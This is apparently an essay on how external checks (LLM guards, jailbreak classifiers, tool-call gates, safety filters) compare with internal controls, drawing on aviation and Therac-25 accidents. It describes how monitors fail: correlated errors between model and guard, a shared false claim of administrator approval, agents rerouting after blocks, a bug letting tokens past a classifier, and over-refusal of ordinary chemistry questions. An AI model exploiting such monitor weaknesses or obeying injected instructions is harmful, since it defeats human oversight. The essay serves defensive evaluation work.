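*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

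Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one statement follows from another. Kohli summarised their independence with a formula for the effective number of votes:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only about 2.6 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable.

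The most recent models do not seem more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. The correlation between these models' errors and those of small, openly available models was only 0.07.

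### One model guarding another

Hossain and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how this affects a guard. Suppose a leading model gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A second model makes the same decisions, and the system raises an alarm whenever the two models disagree.

| Second model | Mistakes caught, out of 80 | Correct decisions questioned, out of 920 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 74 | 74 |
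| Equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model, 66% accurate, with a correlation of 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The equally accurate guard is wrong on only 8% of all decisions but misses 60% of the first model's mistakes. The small model catches more of them but also flags about a third of the correct decisions. A weaker guard can therefore add independence but raise many more false alarms. Similarly, a voting panel that mixed leading and small models had more effective votes than a panel of the three leading models but was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

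Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to look for pairs of models that are less likely to fail together. They compress two models' answers together and measure how much space this saves compared with compressing them separately. If it saves little, the answers have few patterns in common. They also adjust for simple similarities, such as using the same letters equally often. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much overlap in wrong answers as the most similar pairs, after correcting for chance. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict this overlap. The association was modest, so the measure can help developers choose candidate pairs but cannot replace tests of how those pairs fail.

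None of these experiments tested a guard on a working agent. In each, the models did the same task from the same information, which probably increases the overlap in their failures. A guard can have a different task from the agent, which can reduce shared failures even when both use the same model. In Grover's robot trials, GPT-6 Astra declined harmful instructions when asked about them directly, but not while controlling the arm. Giving the guard different information can also help. For example, a gate can look up what a server does before letting an agent shut it down.

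An attacker can also make the agent and its guard fail together if both accept the same false claim, such as a claim of an administrator's approval like the one in Ray's tests.

Developers need to test the guard on the agent's own mistakes, because a guard that catches 90% of a general set of unsafe actions may catch a much smaller share of those the agent judged safe. The graders in such a test should not all be similar models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake.

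### When the protection is the danger

In a joint failure, the check does nothing when it should act. A check that can take control can also do harm by acting when it should not, even if the system it protects is working well.

The stall monitor described earlier, which reads a vane on the fuselage and pushes the nose down, resembles the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep. According to The Independent, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, it activated repeatedly, and at high speed the pilots could not overcome the force.

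On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists nine contributing factors, one of which was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor (quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). According to AirlineRatings, the committee also criticised Boeing for not testing an unwanted activation that moved the tail surface by the full 2.5 degrees MCAS could command, not allowing properly for repeated activations, and making some wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond.

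A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the official Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS in response to false sensor data. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four of these commands in the six-minute flight. A stall warning that shakes the pilot's control column had also started just after takeoff. It relied on the same false readings, so its agreement with MCAS was no evidence that the aircraft was about to stall.

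The investigators disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. The cause makes little difference to the design of MCAS, because sensors can fail for many reasons and the system needed only one false reading to act.

A rough calculation shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose a sensor gives a false, dangerously high reading on 1 flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes 1,000 flights a day. A protection that relies on one sensor will act wrongly about once every 100 days. If it requires two sensors to agree, and 1% of false readings have a cause that affects both, it will act wrongly about once in 27 years.

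However, the protection switches off whenever the sensors disagree, so it may be unavailable when the pilots need it. For MCAS, this risk was worth accepting as long as pilots could fly safely without the system, because an unwanted activation was far more dangerous than a missed one. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing would redesign the system to use more than one sensor.

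The F-16's ground-avoidance system also takes control from a pilot, but its designers tested it extensively for false activations and let the pilot override it. MCAS had a fixed rule and could enforce it, but this did not protect against a false measurement.

### What independence requires

An independent sensor has to keep working in the conditions that make the main system fail. The Therac-25's dose chambers measured the beam directly but gave a false low reading during an overdose. Engineers need to test a sensor at the extremes an accident might produce, as well as in normal operation. Two identical sensors protect against one of them breaking, but fog or glare may defeat both. A different kind of sensor helps in those conditions, provided the two do not interfere with each other. The radars on Uber's test car did interfere with each other.

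Writing the check as a separate program helps, but Knight and Leveson found that different programmers can misunderstand the same part of a problem. A check is more likely to be independent if it solves a simpler or different problem, as the monitor does in the Simplex architecture. The check also needs a separate path to the brakes or the radiation beam. In *The Therac-25*, a look back at the accidents thirty years later, Leveson warns that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

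Buying a learned agent and its guard from different companies doesn't ensure that they fail independently, because their training data may overlap. Developers outside those companies usually cannot find out by how much, but they can measure how often the agent and the guard fail on the same cases. They can also give the guard facts that the agent doesn't have, or use a fixed limit that needs no training data.

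Separate components can also share an error in the specification. If the specification leaves out a hazard, every team that works from it may leave out the same one. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, so it could not have revealed that the software had become a single point of failure. Independence therefore requires some people to look for hazards without starting from the designers' assumptions.

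Those people also need access to information about accidents. In March 1986, AECL told the hospital in Tyler that an overdose was impossible and that no earlier accidents had occurred, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous July. After the second overdose, the Tyler hospital's own physicist worked out how to reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner quote a proposal by J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute that an independent panel should analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before hospitals use it.

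## Tests of internal and external controls on the same system

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 differed in more than their protective circuits, so comparing them leaves some doubt about how much the circuits improved safety. Developers can run a cleaner test on software by running a system with its internal controls alone, then adding an external check and repeating the same tasks. They need to measure the useful work lost as well as the harm prevented, because a check that blocks every action prevents all harm but also stops all useful work. They also need to measure the computing cost, since few operators will pay for a check that costs as much as the system it guards.

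### Claude with and without classifiers

Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse harmful requests, which is an internal control. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added two external checks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the user's request. The other scores the answer after each token and stops it partway if the score crosses a threshold. Both were trained on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's constitutional AI also uses written principles, but to train the model itself rather than a separate check.

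Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without added classifiers, on 5,681 jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks sought answers to questions about chemical weapons and used techniques kept out of the classifiers' training data. Trained refusals alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

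Every item in the set was an attempt to get around safeguards, so the 14% does not measure how often Claude's trained refusals stop a plain harmful request. The researchers also used their jailbreak data to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may inflate the 95%. The average increase in refusals was small, but it was larger for chemistry questions, so most of the extra refusals affect students and chemists.

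A second comparison uses prompts from a public challenge in which Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten target questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers then ran a random tenth of the prompts on four versions of the system.

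| Version | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No refusal training | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Trained refusals and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Trained refusals and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Refusal training prevented about one in eight of the successes, and the two classifiers prevented more than nine in ten of the rest. But most of these prompts failed even on the model with no refusal training, so they are a poor sample of effective attacks. Participants had also written them for a system with classifiers, and might have written different prompts for one that relied on refusals.

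The classifiers in the challenge were also far too strict for normal use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Improved classifiers covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% and let fewer of the sampled prompts succeed, though nobody in the challenge had tried to defeat them.

The classifier correctly flagged one participant's answers but failed to stop them in time, because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have beaten the system completely.

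### A check that reads the model's activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to this system. Its classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it. This made the check more accurate but increased the computation it needed by half, so the researchers looked for a less compute-intensive way to screen most of the traffic first.

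In the final version, a probe on the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores every exchange. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system decides those cases with a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier).

The next table compares the final version with three earlier ones. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

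| Check | Guarded model | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost, compared with the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
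| Probe, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues give an example based on Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses using activation probes as a low-computation first stage before a classifier that needs more.

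The gain in protection is less certain. At the first check's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The guarded models also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. The results also depend on who the attackers are. Paid participants found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

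All four systems had both trained refusals and external checks, so the table can't show how much the refusals contributed, but it does help estimate how much compute a check adds. If the first system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues measured for theirs, the last would add less than 1%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two measurements involved different models.

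The probe is not clearly internal or external because it depends on the model it guards, but it can still add evidence that an external classifier doesn't provide. On jailbreak attempts, its scores agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the test data, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new attacks, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier.

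Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems might feed the classifiers' signals into the model's choice of words. The signals would then help determine the answer, which would make them an internal control.

### A gate on a working agent

An agent usually keeps working after a block, unlike a chatbot, whose answer ends when a classifier stops it. What the agent does next can help or hurt. Ray measured this by running an agent on AgentDojo's tasks with a gate in place.

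The agent ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an openly available model. Its tasks involved banking, a Slack workplace chat, travel bookings and office files, and the material it read contained hidden instructions from an attacker. Before each tool call, a judge scored the call's risk, and the gate dropped calls whose score reached a threshold. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.5, while the lighter gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7. Ray ran 949 episodes in each condition.

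| | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented 41 attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. With the lighter gate, the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without a gate, but the change in attacks across all the tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Both gates also run the judge once for every proposed call.

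About 57 of the 70 tasks lost to the strict gate involved office files, where it prevented no attacks. No attack succeeded in any of the 560 office-file episodes, even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. An operator who used the gate only for the other three kinds of work would have prevented the same 41 attacks and lost about 13 tasks. This applies only to this agent, because a more capable one might have followed the hidden instructions in the office files too.

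The share of calls a gate blocks is a poor measure of how much it reduces task completion. In banking, the strict gate blocked 91% of calls, but the share of completed tasks fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%.

The results may also understate the gate's benefit and cost for better agents. This agent completed only a quarter of its tasks without a gate, so it had less useful work to lose. Ray notes that a small local agent is less vulnerable to this kind of attack than a leading model.

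### What an agent does after a block

Developers often test a judge offline on a fixed set of actions, but a live gate changes which actions the agent proposes.

If the gate blocks an agent from paying a bill, the agent might try again with different details or look for another way to send the money. It might also search the user's email for help and find a hidden instruction that it would not otherwise have read. The judge then has to score actions that don't appear in the developers' recordings. A false alarm can also prevent later actions that the judge would have approved. For example, if the gate wrongly blocks the call that looks up the account number, the agent cannot make the payment.

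Ray repeated the banking, Slack and travel tasks and compared the 389 episodes one by one. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it seemed to cause almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

Some of those differences are probably noise. In the main test, the lighter gate blocked no travel calls, yet successful attacks on travel tasks rose from 8 to 9 and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13. The same agent can therefore give different results when nothing has changed, so the 22 new attacks can't all be attributed to blocking. Running each condition several times would help separate the effect of blocking from noise.

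The argument that offline scores are not enough doesn't depend on those counts. Ray proves that no method can use only the judge's scores and recordings of an agent without a gate to reliably predict how much a gate will have to intervene. The proof uses an example of two systems that behave identically until their first block.

An agent's reaction to being blocked also affects which gate is best. Ray calculated the effect in a simple model where an agent takes two steps and may retry after a block, with the chance of an unsafe run limited to 5%. A gate with a fixed threshold has to block an average of 1.14 safe actions per run, while one that uses the run's history, including its own earlier blocks, has to block only 0.55.

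Offline and live results can differ widely, as they did on the Slack tasks. Ray's offline test measured how often a judge gave an attacker's goal a higher score than an ordinary request, so guessing would get 50%. The judge in the strict gate got 44% on the Slack items, and Gemma-2-9B got 84%. In the live test, the strict gate cut successful attacks on Slack from 25 to 3. With Gemma as the judge, 20 to 28 attacks succeeded, depending on the threshold.

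The gates' different thresholds explain much of this reversal. The strict gate blocked 60% of the Slack calls, which will stop many attacks even if the judge is bad at choosing which calls to block. Ray tried Gemma only at thresholds of 0.90 and above, where it blocked no more than 3%. The offline test also used written goals instead of tool calls, and only five of its Slack items were attacks. A fairer test would set both gates to block the same share of calls, then compare how many attacks succeed and how many tasks are completed.

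Gemma was more active in banking, where its offline score was 92%. At the lowest of its three thresholds, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9, a change that could easily be due to chance. The share of completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

### Training and design as alternatives to a gate

Developers can also train an agent to resist hidden instructions. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested this on the easiest AgentDojo tasks with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

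| Version of the model | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24% | 24.85% |
| Further training on example responses | 0.91% | 31.82% |
| The same, plus training on pairs of better and worse responses | 0.00% | 28.18% |

The original model started at almost the same point as Ray's agent. Training cut the attacks by about as much as the strict gate did, but the share of completed tasks rose instead of falling. This is good evidence that an internal control doesn't have to reduce useful work. It doesn't show which kind of control is better, because the models and tasks were different, or whether a gate would still help the trained model, because nobody in this comparison tried the two together.

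CaMeL, a design for agents that handle untrusted text, changes the structure of the agent instead of its training. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how it works:

1. One language model turns the user's request into a plan, without reading any untrusted text.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools.
3. Separate software carries out the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every tool call.

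A user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to send a private file to a stranger. The model that reads the email cannot send anything, and the instruction cannot change the plan. If the attacker tries to alter an address that the plan uses, the software can block the transfer because the address came from an untrusted source. CaMeL therefore has a constraint inside the process that chooses actions and a gate outside it, so its results cannot be credited to either one alone.

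*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. The claim about attacks is easy to believe because the protection follows from the design, but the effect on task completion is harder to judge. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs to know the format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output when it arrives. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave the format out, and the researchers had to add it, as CaMeL's original developers had done.

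The researchers regard this as a small, one-time documentation job. That seems fair for a company with a fixed set of tools, but less so for an agent that has to use unfamiliar ones. Comparing the agents' useful work would require giving both the same descriptions.

### Penalties and filters in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers can directly compare penalties for unsafe actions with shields in this setting. Shields that replace actions are often called safety filters.

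Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared the two with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. Their filter limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest obstacle:

$$\text{approach speed} \le \alpha h$$

Here $h$ is the distance to the obstacle and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach at a given distance. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the obstacle is 0.5 m away, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy outputs a velocity of 3 m/s straight towards the obstacle, the filter cuts this to 1 m/s. The filter does not change any sideways movement.

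The penalty uses the same rule. It grows with how far the policy's choice goes past the limit and with the size of the correction the filter would make. With the weights Yang and colleagues used, it would take about 300 points off the reward in this example.

They trained four policies and ran each in more than 1,000 random layouts. The filter could stay on after training or come off.

| Training method | Reached the goal, with filter | Reached the goal, without filter |
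|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The plain reward is a weak baseline because it subtracted only one point for hitting an obstacle, while a single step at full speed towards the goal could earn 20. A policy trained on it had little incentive to slow down, so the 51.4% reflects the relative size of the penalty and the reward more than how well penalties can work.

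With the penalty alone, the robot failed in about one layout in 12. Training with both controls and keeping the filter on reduced this to one in 100. The penalty made almost no difference while the filter was on, but it helped once the filter was removed. The policy trained with the filter and no penalty then did worse than the policy trained on the plain reward alone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses the cause, known as action aliasing. A filter may replace many unsafe actions with the same safe one. The policy then gets the same reward whether its proposed action is slightly unsafe or reckless, so training favors neither. Designers commonly fix this by adding a penalty whenever the filter changes an action, often based on the size of the change.

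A penalty of this kind is a useful backup if the filter fails, but a robot that succeeds in 92.7% of layouts without its filter is still far less safe than one with the filter running. Yang and colleagues also tested the policy that had both kinds of training on a real humanoid robot with no filter. It avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, but they did not report how often it failed.

Two papers support training a system with the same check it will use afterward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent crossed a slippery grid containing lava. With only a penalty for falling in, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. A shield that masked risky moves reduced the falls to a few, and the agent earned a high reward early on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter during training and use so that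 the policy learns strategies that avoid needless interventions.

### An older test with a drone

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares penalties with a safety filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and angle. Without a penalty or a filter, the drone broke a limit on 82.8% of training steps. The best penalty reduced this to 67.0%. Raising that penalty tenfold increased it to 74.5%, and with still higher penalties the drone did not learn the task. With the filter, the drone broke a limit on 0.22% of steps.

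The task made it unusually hard for a penalty to prevent violations, because the figure of eight was slightly larger than the permitted area and a drone that followed it accurately had to break the rule. Starting every training run from a safe position and receiving a penalty for each correction also helped the filtered version. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies for a real drone in a more realistic simulation, the gap was much smaller. The version with a penalty broke a limit on 14.3% of training steps, and the versions with the filter did so on 2.7% to 11.9%.

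The filter did not reduce the drone's performance. With the filter on, the best filtered version scored 214 out of 250 points for following the path, and the best penalty version scored 210. No version broke a limit during these tests, but every version did when the researchers turned the filter off.

The filter took more computing because it planned 20 steps ahead each time it checked an action. In the simple simulation, each training step took about five times as long. But the filtered drone reached 80% of its final score in about a seventh as many steps as the fastest penalty version, which would make up for the slower steps. It needed a little over half as many steps to reach a score of 200, so that took nearly three times as long in total. The more realistic simulation was already slow, so the filter added only about 14% to the time for each step.

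### Results and confounds

Each row of the table compares a system that has an internal control with the same kind of system after designers added an external one. The tests define harm in different ways. For Claude, it is a jailbreak that gets a detailed answer to a dangerous question, and for the drone, it is flying even a few centimetres past a limit. Some tests also involve people trying hard to defeat the check, while others involve only a policy that makes mistakes. Because of these differences, the size of the improvement in one row doesn't indicate how well a similar check would work in another.

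| Test | Harm with internal control alone | Harm with external control added | Useful work | Added computing | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chemical-weapons jailbreaks | 86% succeeded | Under 5% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% | Attacks only; developers used jailbreak data to set thresholds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts from the public challenge | About 14% succeeded | 0.5% | About 44% of ordinary traffic refused | Two classifiers built from the same model as the one they guard | Participants wrote the prompts for the guarded system |
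| Qwen agent, strict gate | 4.7% of episodes | 0.4% | Completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0% | One judge run per call | Weak agent; no successful attacks in 59% of episodes even without a gate |
| Qwen agent, lighter gate | 4.7% of episodes | 3.2%, possibly chance | Completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 24.3% | One judge run per call | Different judge and threshold from the strict gate |
| Simulated robot, penalty against penalty and filter | 8.1% of runs failed | 1.0% | Included in the failure rate | One short formula per step | Simple simulation with known obstacles |
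| Simulated drone, best penalty against filter | Limits broken on 67.0% of training steps | 0.22% | Score rose from 210 to 214 out of 250 | About five times as long per training step | Path went outside the limits; filtered version also had safe starts and a different penalty |
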